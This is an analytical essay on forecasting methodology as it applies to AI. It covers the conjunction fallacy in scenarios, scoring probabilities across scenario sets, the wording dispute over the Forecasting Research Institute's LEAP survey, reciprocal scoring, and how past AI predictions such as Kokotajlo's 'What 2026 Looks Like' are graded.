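Two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone. Psychologists call a judgment that breaks this rule the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it in July 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations, also in 1983. Everyone answered on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

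The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension. The longer story seemed more than three times as probable as an event it contained. The gap was smaller for a question about American oil consumption, with estimates of 0.22% for a 30% drop and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. A group of 245 students in British Columbia put the probability of a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2%, and that of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%.

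Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the trouble lies in the causal link. People find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and this higher number then pulls up their estimate for cause and effect together. Say that a leak has a 20% chance, that a hundred or more developers by 2032 is 50% likely after a leak, and that without one it is 10% likely. Then:

- a leak and a hundred developers: 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%
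- a hundred developers, by any route: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%

A reader with the leak vividly in mind starts from 50%, and she may not come down far enough to reach either figure.

The congress experiment can also be read as showing that the 0.14% estimate was too low, because the people who judged the suspension alone may never have thought of Poland. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody individually broke the rule. A perfectly consistent forecaster could raise her estimate of a suspension after somebody pointed out a route to it that she had missed. The estimates can't show whether this reading is right, and the outcome doesn't help. Neither event happened in 1983, which is what anyone would expect whether the probability was 0.14% or 0.47%.

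This defence doesn't work when the same person judges both versions. In the best-known case, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second. Practising physicians made the same error when they ranked the likely symptoms of patients in cases such as a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

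The experiment closest to scenario writing concerned a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the combined statement was instead that Mr F. had had a heart attack and another man, Mr G., was over 55, the share fell to 29%. The error was twice as common when the two facts had a plausible link.

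Small changes to the question brought the error rate down again. In another version, students estimated what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher than the first for 65% of the students. That fell to 31% when they first had to estimate the share of men over 55, to 25% when the question instead asked how many of 100 men fit each description, and to 11% with both changes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases disappear once a question asks for frequencies, a claim Collins examines at length in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. These results support much of Gigerenzer's claim, but nobody can survey a hundred versions of 2030. A forecaster can imagine them and count how many include a given event, though it is less clear that this helps as much as it does with real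 men in a real survey. Tversky and Kahneman also concede that they designed their problems to provoke the error, so the percentages don't measure how common it is in ordinary forecasting.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but they consider scenarios highly misleading as the main tool for estimating that probability. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they point to a bias in favour of plans. A story follows one path, so it suits a plan that succeeds through a series of likely steps. Failure can usually happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, so any one story about it is less convincing. If an international inspection regime for AI needs twenty steps, and each has a 90% chance once the previous ones have succeeded, the regime will fail 88% of the time, even though no single way of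 failing is more than 10% likely.

### Telling several stories

Imagining several scenarios can lead people to overestimate their combined probability. Consultants who sell scenario exercises claim that clients become less overconfident when they imagine how they might be wrong. Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tried the technique on experts and reported the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After the experts had imagined the scenarios, the probabilities they gave to a set of outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, added up to more than 1. Each story had made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts had not lowered the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

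The main finding of Tetlock's book is that "foxes", who are open-minded and draw on many ideas, predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. The economics website Econlib (2006) describes the scenario chapter as an exception to this finding. This is plausible because a person has to take a story seriously before it can distort her judgement, and foxes take more stories seriously.

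How much this costs depends on what the forecaster does next. Suppose she gives probabilities for the number of organisations that can train the strongest AI systems in 2032, then works through a scenario for each outcome and answers again (the figures are invented):

| Organisations in 2032 | Before | After | After, minus ten points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 2 to 9 | 40% | 45% | 35% |
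| 10 to 99 | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| 100 or more | 20% | 35% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | 140% | 100% |

Under the version of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all outcomes, the last column scores 0.04 better than the one before it, whatever happens. She can therefore correct an excess over 100% without knowing anything about the future. Whether the corrected answer scores better than her original one depends on the outcome. If the number turns out to be between 2 and 9, her original answer scores 0.50 and the corrected one 0.57, which is worse. If it turns out to be 100 or more, the original scores 0.90 and the corrected one 0.77, which is better. The scenarios have spread her probabilities more evenly, and she gains from that only if she was too sure of the outcome she first thought most likely.

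### Wider ranges and firmer opinions

Overconfidence also shows in ranges. If a forecaster is 90% sure of each range she gives, about nine in ten should contain the true value. If only half do, her ranges are too narrow. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments in which MBA students picked strategic issues they cared about and gave ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market shares. The students widened their ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, which makes extreme stories believable and so offsets another bias, the tendency to set ranges too narrowly.

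In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 subjects forecast how a variable, such as world population or the murder rate in Chicago, would change over the next fifty years. Before forecasting, they read one scenario, two scenarios or none about how it might change. Those who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none, and those who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one.

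In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) offer two possible reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they were answering a second time. The students also knew more about their topics than Kuhn and Sniezek's psychology undergraduates did about theirs. But the results may not conflict at all. Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence separately from subjective uncertainty, and they found that the number and type of scenarios did affect uncertainty. A person can reasonably give a wider range and feel surer of it, since a wider range is more likely to contain the truth.

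Neither result measures accuracy. Calling the wider ranges an improvement would require knowing how often the old and new ranges contained the true values. This also applies to the experiment in which Derbyshire and colleagues widened people's ranges by asking for "surprising" values.

Phadnis and colleagues studied the question with experts facing a real decision. American transport agencies were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next thirty years, and invited company executives, government planners and others to one-day workshops. Each expert worked through one scenario in a group and later heard about all the others. At one port, the experts' average confidence in their recommendations was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, although 198 of the 285 judgements had changed.

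The direction of the changes is more telling, because it tended to match the scenario each expert had worked through. The experts judged the investments again after working through a single scenario and before hearing about the rest. When an investment was useful in the expert's own scenario, 63% of changed judgements had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When it was wasteful in that scenario, 69% had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Yet the researchers had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so experts had no reason to think their own was the most likely, and the questionnaire asked whether the agency should invest at all, over thirty years of unknown conditions. The experts may have discovered merits or faults that would matter in any future, which would be a real gain. But this is unlikely to account for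 the whole shift, since investments deemed neither useful nor wasteful showed no such lean. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their minds about half as often as the average.

### The Good Judgment Project's training

Unlike these experiments, the Good Judgment Project scored probabilities against events. The project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. It taught some of its forecasters to use scenarios, in an experiment that Collins summarises in *Better forecasting*. Over four years, forecasters answered questions about politics and economics. Some learned to reason with scenarios, which meant identifying the drivers behind a question, examining their assumptions, and considering a best and a worst case. Others learned to reason with probabilities, which meant starting from how often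 similar events had happened, combining estimates, using statistical models and watching for common biases. Both groups had less than an hour of training a year, and a comparison group had none.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, as measured by Brier scores, by around 10%, which would lower an average score of 0.20 to 0.18. Training helped in all four years. The gain is modest but remarkable for so little teaching, because such lessons rarely improve people's decisions.

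Scenarios damaged the judgement of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study and helped his tournament forecasters, but the two groups did different things. The forecasters' scenario training included the rule that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, which the experts had broken. It taught a method to use on many questions rather than immersing anyone in a finished narrative. Forecasters also found out within months whether they had been right. Because the training combined scenarios with the 100% rule, the 10% improvement can't be credited to the scenarios alone, and training without the rule might have done harm.

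The tournament's questions limit how far the result extends. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the questions had to be neither too easy nor too hard, and had to resolve soon so that forecasters got quick feedback. The organisers chose events that experts had judged in advance to be between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the project's methods also work on rare and extreme events, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. A claim such as "ten organisations will pass a given level of computing power by 2029" may well fall within the tested range of likelihood, though perhaps not the tested range of time, whereas the exact course of a long AI scenario is far outside both.

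### When a scenario exercise helps

A scenario exercise can improve a forecaster's probabilities by showing her an overlooked route to an outcome, or by making her take other outcomes seriously when she was too sure of one. It is likely to distort them when she spends a day on a single story, or when she judges a story's probability by how easily she can picture it. The same workshop can do both, and which effect is stronger depends in large part on how the participants record their judgements.

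The experiments suggest that a participant should write down her probabilities for a complete list of outcomes before she sees any scenario, so that she can later tell how much the stories have changed them. When a story suggests a new route, such as the leak, she should estimate the probability of the cause, and of the effect with and without it, and combine the three as in the calculation that gave 18%. Estimating the parts separately halved the errors about heart attacks. She should then revise the whole list so that it adds up to 100%. If the probability of a hundred developers has risen from 12% to 18%, the other outcomes must lose six points in total, and she should be able to say which have become less likely and why. If she can't, the increase probably reflects how persuasive the story was more than what she learned from it.

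## Assigning probabilities across a set of scenarios

A scorer can mark a whole list of probabilities together, provided that exactly one item on the list will happen. Mathematicians call such a list a partition. The usual score is the form of the Brier score that sums the squared errors over all n outcomes:

Brier score = (q₁ − x₁)² + (q₂ − x₂)² + … + (qₙ − xₙ)²

Each outcome has its own q and x. The score runs from 0, for someone who gave 100% to the right outcome, to 2, for someone who gave 100% to a wrong one. With three outcomes, a forecaster who gives each a probability of one third gets 0.67 whichever one occurs.

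Published scenario sets are rarely partitions, in which every possible future fits exactly one scenario. The ministry's grid covers only the extremes of three developers and three hundred, so a world with forty fits neither, and the Government Office for Science's first set kept only five of 32 combinations. A forecaster can complete such a set in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

### Completing the list

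The ministry could redefine the categories so that the four cells of the grid cover every outcome. It might replace "three or three hundred" developers with "fewer than thirty" or "thirty or more", and ask whether a treaty on joint inspections is in force. But each story would then be only one example of its cell. The cell with many developers and no treaty would include the story about the model leak, but also an uneventful world in which cheap chips attract two hundred law-abiding firms.

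Another remedy is to keep the stories and add an entry for "other". The risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed this in 1981, in reply to critics who said that nobody could list every way in which a complex installation might fail. A forecaster can give "other" a probability without knowing what it contains, which answers the planners' worry about outcomes that nobody can list. The trouble is that detailed stories leave nearly everything to "other". Someone who gives five such stories 1% each and "other" 95% will score

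0.05² + 5 × 0.01² = 0.003

if none of the stories comes true. That is an almost perfect score, and the ministry has learned almost nothing. Somebody also has to decide how far events may depart from a story before they count as "other".

The third option is to ask which scenario reality will most resemble. Apart from ties, there is always exactly one answer, and the scenarios can stay detailed. It is less clear how to measure resemblance. Suppose three scenarios have 3, 30 and 300 developers, and the real number turns out to be 100. By subtraction, the scenario with 30 is closest, because it is off by 70 while the one with 300 is off by 200. By ratio, the scenario with 300 is closest, because 100 is a third of 300 but more than three times 30. The closest scenario may also be a poor match, since an outcome of ten thousand developers would count as a success for the scenario with 300. The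 probabilities also depend on which other scenarios are in the set. Adding a fourth scenario with 100 developers would lower the probabilities of the scenarios with 30 and 300, because it would be the closest match for some outcomes previously assigned to them, although nothing about the future had changed.

### The LEAP question

The Forecasting Research Institute used a closest-match question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe the project, which began in June 2025 and sends a survey about every month to 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting competitions, answer the same questions. The first survey included three scenarios for the end of 2030, which in shortened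 form are:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would take, with the usual editing | Novels that could win a Pulitzer |
| Science | Good literature reviews, but breakthroughs remain human | Fast improvements, with human assistants | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
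| Cars | None can drive everywhere | They can go wherever a human driver can | They are also 99.9% safer, and drive off-road |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Do so anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts if some system can do the work about as reliably as a suitable professional in 2025, for no more than that professional's pay. Fixing both standards at 2025 levels should stop voters from raising them as they get used to better machines.

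No simple rule could sort every possible outcome in 2030 into these three scenarios. One respondent expected rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robotics, and it isn't obvious how to weigh household robotics against fields such as fiction writing. In December 2030, the Institute will therefore ask the panel, or a similar one, "Which scenario best matches the level of AI capabilities progress to date?" In 2025, respondents forecast the percentage of panelists who will choose each scenario. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 14%, and the public gave it 26%.

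### Shares of a vote and chances of winning

Murphy and colleagues originally reported the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely mirror the rapid scenario, but described it in a footnote as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. The question, printed in an appendix, did not ask for either probability.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. She compared it to an American election, where a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the votes doesn't show whether his chance of winning is 70%, 80% or 90%.

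The table shows how much the scores depend on how the answers are interpreted. It assumes that in December 2030 the panel votes 20% slow, 50% moderate and 30% rapid. It scores two answers, the experts' average and "100% moderate", first as forecasts of the vote shares and then as probabilities that each scenario will get the most votes.

| Answer (slow / moderate / rapid) | Score as shares | Score as probabilities |
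|---|---|---|
| 28 / 49 / 23 | 0.011 | 0.391 |
| 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.380 | 0 |

The experts' average is very accurate as a forecast of vote shares but rather underconfident as a forecast of the winner. A person who is certain that "moderate" will win with half the votes should answer 50 when asked for its vote share and 100 when asked for its probability of winning.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal works out how a single expert's answers can differ. In titotal's simplified example, the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress the remaining 77%, and she thinks the panel is fallible.

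- **Will progress be rapid?** She answers 23%.
- **Will "rapid" get the most votes?** She thinks it has a 90% chance of doing so if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her answer is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.
- **What share will "rapid" get?** Out of 57 panelists, she expects 49 to choose it if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The average is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 ≈ 21 votes, or 37% (titotal's post has 35%, apparently a slip).

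An expert who reasoned flawlessly would thus have answered 37% to the Institute's question, and readers of the original paper would have greatly overestimated how likely she thought rapid progress was. An expert's answer is usually higher than her actual probability for a scenario she thinks unlikely, because she expects some panelists to vote for it even if it doesn't happen.

The third calculation takes an average because the Institute scores such answers by squared error, and the average share has the lowest expected squared error. This also answers a question Bouchard raises. She imagines someone who sees a 51% chance of a leap to superhuman AI so obvious that everyone will vote "rapid", and a 49% chance of no progress at all. She asks whether that person should answer 100%, which is the share in the likelier case, or 51%. The best answer is 51% because it is the average share, even though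 the actual share will be either 100% or 0%.

The expected vote share equals the probability if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. Otherwise the expected share is a different probability, the chance that a panelist picked at random in December 2030 will vote "rapid". That is sensible to forecast, and the Institute could have described the 23% that way.

### The Institute's reply

Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied under Bouchard's post, saying he was not stating an official position. He agreed that the paper should have included the words "best matching". He defended the word "probability" by citing wisdom-of-crowds methods, and said that forecasting the panel's verdict lets the Institute reward accuracy. His co-author Ezra Karger made a related argument to titotal, saying that even if a stubborn expert will call progress rapid no matter what happens, it is still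 useful to know what he thinks his colleagues will say.

The argument about rewards is sound, because without an agreed verdict in 2030 there would be nothing to score. Karger's argument is weaker, because one number can't separate an expert's view of AI from their view of the panel. As titotal points out, an answer of 50% can come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it, or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random.

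By 2 December the Institute had changed the wording. Its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, now states that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but it is doubtful whether respondents answered that question, because the scenarios and rules took up three and a half pages and nothing at the end reminded them what to estimate. One respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted that he had taken the question to be about which scenario would win. If many others did the same, or gave the chance of rapid progress, the 23% averages answers to different questions, and rewording the result cannot separate them.

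Karger also objected that the mistake had no large effect on the paper's results, because each of its five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. He is right about the paper as a whole, and titotal accepts the point. But the mistake still matters when readers quote the 23% by itself, which they are likely to do because it is the survey's most direct answer about the speed of AI.

As a replacement, titotal proposes three questions: how likely each kind of progress is, how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will recognise rapid progress if it happens. The first would reveal what experts believe, and titotal suggests scoring the other two. The second can be scored, but the third applies only if progress is rapid in the respondent's own estimation. The scorer can't know whether that condition has been met, so she would need someone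 outside the panel to decide.

The Forecasting Research Institute returned to the subject in June 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a new survey in which panelists estimated when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive. A date is easier to interpret than a share of votes, though someone must still decide when the scenario has arrived.

### How slow the slow scenario is

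Bouchard's original complaint was that respondents had only three scenarios to choose from, and she thought even the slowest came close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly everything. She later pointed to that scenario's household robots. Metaculus forecasters, whom she considers optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable and general household robot until mid-2032, more than a year after the scenario has robots loading dishwashers. The comparison is rough because the scenario's robots are slow and need occasional help.

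Murphy replied that "best matching" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, so if AI had stopped improving in 2025, that scenario would still be the closest of the three. He added that some people thought it had already come true. His own paper leaned towards that reading, summarising the 28% as the chance of a plateau "at close-to-current levels". The slow scenario's authors thus saw it as nearly a standstill, while Bouchard read the same page as describing nearly a revolution. Panelists who disagree this much about the AI of 2025 may disagree as much about the AI of 2030, and then the vote will partly measure how they read the scenarios.

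The three scenarios form a partition, as Murphy maintains, but the lowest one is very wide. It runs from no progress to machines that do half of a freelance programmer's day-long jobs, so nobody can tell from the 28% how likely a standstill is. A government that wanted to know whether AI might stall would need a fourth scenario.

It is harder to say whether the choice of scenarios also influenced the answers. People who see a fairly advanced world labeled "slow" may come to think of it as the minimum to expect. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the Institute, doubted that this effect was strong, because respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, as though they considered it a reasonable minimum. Bouchard answered that Tereick could have used a high figure to support the same argument, by saying that respondents had not been misled by the label. The only real test is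 to give different versions to different people, and such tests can reveal surprisingly large differences. In a 2023 survey that Bouchard cites, AI researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing all human "tasks", but 2116 when the question was about "occupations". Murphy disputes that the two words mean the same, but he agrees that wording matters and says that LEAP is running its own tests.

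### Letting a panel decide the outcome

Murphy and colleagues list the panelists' December 2030 vote under "ground truth", but a forecaster who predicts the vote well has predicted expert opinion. She has predicted the state of AI only to the extent that expert opinion tracks it. The advantage of a vote is that panelists can judge a whole scenario at once, including its novels, robots and cancer cures, which no statistical office measures together.

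It is also uncertain who will vote. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists, but by the paper's count they make up 22% of the experts. If the composition changes significantly, the Institute will recruit a panel with the original mix, so respondents had to forecast the votes of people who may not have joined yet. This uncertainty probably does little harm, because the different professions gave similar forecasts. Many of the voters will also have been forecasters, and they may sincerely find it easier to conclude that the scenario they expected has happened. They would gain little by deliberately voting for their own predictions, because with 339 voters, one vote moves a share by only 0.3 percentage points.

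LEAP also uses experts in a narrower role, for a question on whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. If there is a solution and its authors credit AI, five mathematicians from the field will vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and probably necessary to the solution. Two such panels might still disagree, but they would be reading and judging the same proof, whereas two people who vote "moderate" in 2030 may have entirely different reasons.

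At the other extreme, the first survey asked respondents for probabilities on how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale from a leading brand of windscreen wiper to the rise of humans. The experts put the chance that AI will matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution at 32%. These probabilities can't be scored, because the Institute considers the question inherently subjective and will never resolve it. The survey also reports a share of votes, which can be scored, but readers can't recover respondents' beliefs from it.

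Forecasts of ordinary measurements avoid this choice and produce results sooner. In a late 2025 LEAP survey, panelists predicted how well AI would do on a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that performance on such tests outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The scenario question will produce one vote after five years, which is far too little to judge anyone's calibration.

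### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions never get a verdict, or get one too late to be of use. Karger and colleagues proposed a method for these in 2021, which they called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster has to predict what other skilled forecasters will say. If f is her answer and m is, for example, the median answer of a second group, her score could be

(f − m)²

and she does best, on average, by giving the value of m that she expects. This seems to reward conformity, but there is a reason why it may also reward honesty. If the others are competent and see the same evidence, whatever persuades her should persuade them too, so her best guess about their answer is her best guess about the event. She can get her score within days, even for an event in 2100.

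The reasoning fails when she knows something the others don't. Suppose she has seen unpublished results and puts the chance of rapid progress at 60%, but expects the other group to say 30%. To score well, she should answer 30%, so her information is lost. A group can also agree for bad reasons. If everyone expected everyone else to say 50%, they would all say 50% and get perfect scores. A good reciprocal score shows that a forecaster understands informed opinion, but doesn't show whether that opinion is right.

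The December 2030 vote is less exposed to these problems. The forecaster who has seen the unpublished results can expect the voters to know about them by then, so she has reason to use them. In reciprocal scoring, the other group answers now, so no later event can correct a mistake that everyone shares.

Murphy and colleagues name reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasters against their peers, as one candidate for future LEAP questions, though the Institute is still running experiments to find out which such measure best encourages accuracy. They cite the 2021 study as evidence that combined expert forecasts of a similar kind proved accurate in hindsight. That supports trusting the group's average more than it supports using the method to rank individuals, because a well-informed dissenter would rank near the bottom. The Institute could check the method on LEAP's questions about test results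 and electricity use by scoring the same people against their peers and later against the facts, then seeing whether the two rankings agree.

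## Checking the separate claims in AI scenarios

No panel votes on most AI scenarios. Critics usually judge a scenario's accuracy by splitting it into separate claims, marking each one right or wrong, and adding up the marks. This method doesn't require the author's help and works on old texts. But the grader has to decide many things the author left open, and those decisions can change the result substantially.

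Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT and four years before AI 2027. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. Early in 2025, Jonny Spicer graded the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). He took his method from Arb Research, a consultancy that had scored predictions in the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech (2022) described their predictions as neither great nor terrible in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*.

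### Choosing the claims

Spicer tried to record everything he could reasonably state as a meaningful prediction. Some of the claims were loose, such as the remark in the 2022 chapter that "the hype is building". He recorded 33 claims and later found he had missed two. One was about 2022 but appeared in the 2024 chapter, and the other, about the growth of the chatbot market, contained the word "predict".

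He also had to decide where one claim ends and the next begins. In a single sentence about 2023, Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest models would have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up a significant share of Nvidia's chips. If only three of these four things came true, a grader could record three hits and a miss, or one miss for the whole sentence.

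Arb's scores for Clarke show how much a result can depend on splitting a prediction into separate claims. In 1986 Clarke wrote that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would be working as undersea explorers, builders, crime fighters, nuclear inspectors and companions, among other jobs. Arb scored these five jobs separately and marked four correct, all but companions. A grader who required the whole sentence to be true would have counted no hits.

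### Deciding what would make a claim true

Spicer marked each claim for correctness on Arb's scale:

- 0: unambiguously wrong
- 1: ambiguous, or a near miss
- 2: unambiguously right

He scored the claims in about an hour, or less than two minutes per claim, mostly by intuition and with an occasional web search. He changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, a forecaster who works with Kokotajlo. Lifland did not review every claim carefully.

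Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run up to 2024 would use "something like" 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Spicer first compared this with a model trained on 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth as many. A reader pointed out that Grok-2, also trained in 2024, used 3 × 10²⁵, and Spicer agreed that it was the better comparison. By that comparison, the prediction was too high by a factor of less than two. Readers could still disagree about whether that is close enough to count as "something like" the predicted figure.

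Graders disagree about vaguer claims even when they agree on the facts. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2024 the hype would begin to fade and growth in chatbot users would slow. Spicer listed this among the claims that seemed most wrong to him, while a commenter found it "completely on the money". Kokotajlo conceded in the comments that a predicted development involving the Mormons had not happened, but suggested that things might be roughly on track anyway, since Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had founded Truth Social. If a grader accepts such substitutes, hardly any claim about a social trend can be marked wrong.

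Sometimes the grader supplies the deadline. Most of the predictions Arb collected had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. Clarke wrote in 1960 that the time would "certainly come" when surgeons could operate on patients a world away, but he set no deadline. Arb therefore gave the prediction a 1997 deadline and marked it wrong because such operations were rare.

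Scorers disagree most about the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In one widely repeated count, 115 of his 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu graded the list of predictions cited for that figure and got 7%. Luu grades predictions as they are written, though he sometimes gives half credit. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9, but would have given him 7 or 8 if he had given credit for getting the general direction right.

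### Weighting by difficulty

An author can get a high hit rate by predicting the obvious. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 public bets out of 23, and Luu explains that he mostly takes the safe side of other people's bold claims. To allow for this, Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction at the time its author made it:

1. already generally known
2. the consensus among experts
3. speculative, but in line with the trend
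4. ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. prescient, with no trend to go on

Spicer used the same scale and multiplied correctness by difficulty to get a score from 0 to 10, which Arb calls "smartness". A fully correct claim of difficulty 4 scores 8, while a near miss of the same difficulty scores 4, the same as a fully correct statement of expert consensus.

Multiplying in this way rewards long shots. If a claim has probability p of being right, is otherwise plainly wrong, and has difficulty d, its expected smartness is

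2 × p × d

A claim of difficulty 1 that is certain to come true scores 2. A claim of difficulty 5 scores higher on average if it has more than a 20% chance of coming true, because a difficult claim that fails scores no lower than an easy one that fails. An author who knew the scale could therefore raise her average by adding difficult claims that will probably fail.

The grader also rates difficulty already knowing the outcome. Every claim Spicer marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. This could be because harder predictions fail more often, but a grader who knows that a prediction failed may also remember it as more speculative than it seemed at the time. Arb and Spicer could have reduced this risk by having one person rate difficulty and another, separately, check the outcomes.

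### Adding up the marks

Spicer's results by year were as follows, with the totals and averages worked out from his yearly figures:

| Year described | Fully correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong | Claims | Average correctness (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

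The bottom row of Spicer's table lists 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong claims instead of 9 and 7. Adding the 19 correct claims gives 33, but he reports a total of 35. He may have added two claims without updating every figure. He also reports an average correctness of 1.43, which does not match the rows. These errors are too small to affect his conclusion that Kokotajlo foresaw the pace of progress remarkably well.

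What to do with the nine ambiguous claims matters more. Kokotajlo was fully right on 54% of all the claims, gets 67% if each ambiguous claim counts as half a hit, and gets 73% if the grader leaves them out. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, uses the third method for the science-fiction writers. He had asked Arb for the study because he wanted to know whether reasonably thoughtful people can foresee technology decades ahead. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored hundreds of predictions. For those that looked at least thirty years ahead, the shares of correct predictions were:

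| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| About technology alone | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Difficulty 4 or 5 | 48% | 58% | 6% |
| Difficult, about technology alone, and dated | 83% | 55% | 0% |

Asimov's record can look mediocre or excellent, depending on how his ambiguous predictions are counted. His hit rate is 83% (five hits and one miss) if the four ambiguous predictions are left out, and 50% if they count as failures. Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, partly because he thinks the predictions were far from obvious. He considers Heinlein's record poor and Clarke's somewhere in between, but admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate.

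Spicer compared Kokotajlo's predictions with Asimov's. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for smartness, while Asimov averaged 0.82 and 2.50. Dividing smartness by correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims that earned credit, with fully correct claims counting double. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov, so Kokotajlo's lead in smartness comes entirely from being right more often, and Asimov's successes were, if anything, harder. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most about three. Even within those three years, Kokotajlo's share of fully correct claims fell from 78% to 44%.

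### Letting a language model do the grading

Arb's project took about eight weeks of one person's work, so Spicer tested whether a language model could do it with less labor. He gave the text of "What 2026 Looks Like" to o3-mini, a small OpenAI model of early 2025, and asked it twice to list the predictions in each passage. He had tried several procedures and kept the one whose count came closest to his own. The model listed 29 claims, of which he judged 23 valid, including the two he had missed. It also merged separate claims, overlooked several, and invented a date of 2030 for a prediction about China and Taiwan, which it then scored as though 2030 had already passed.

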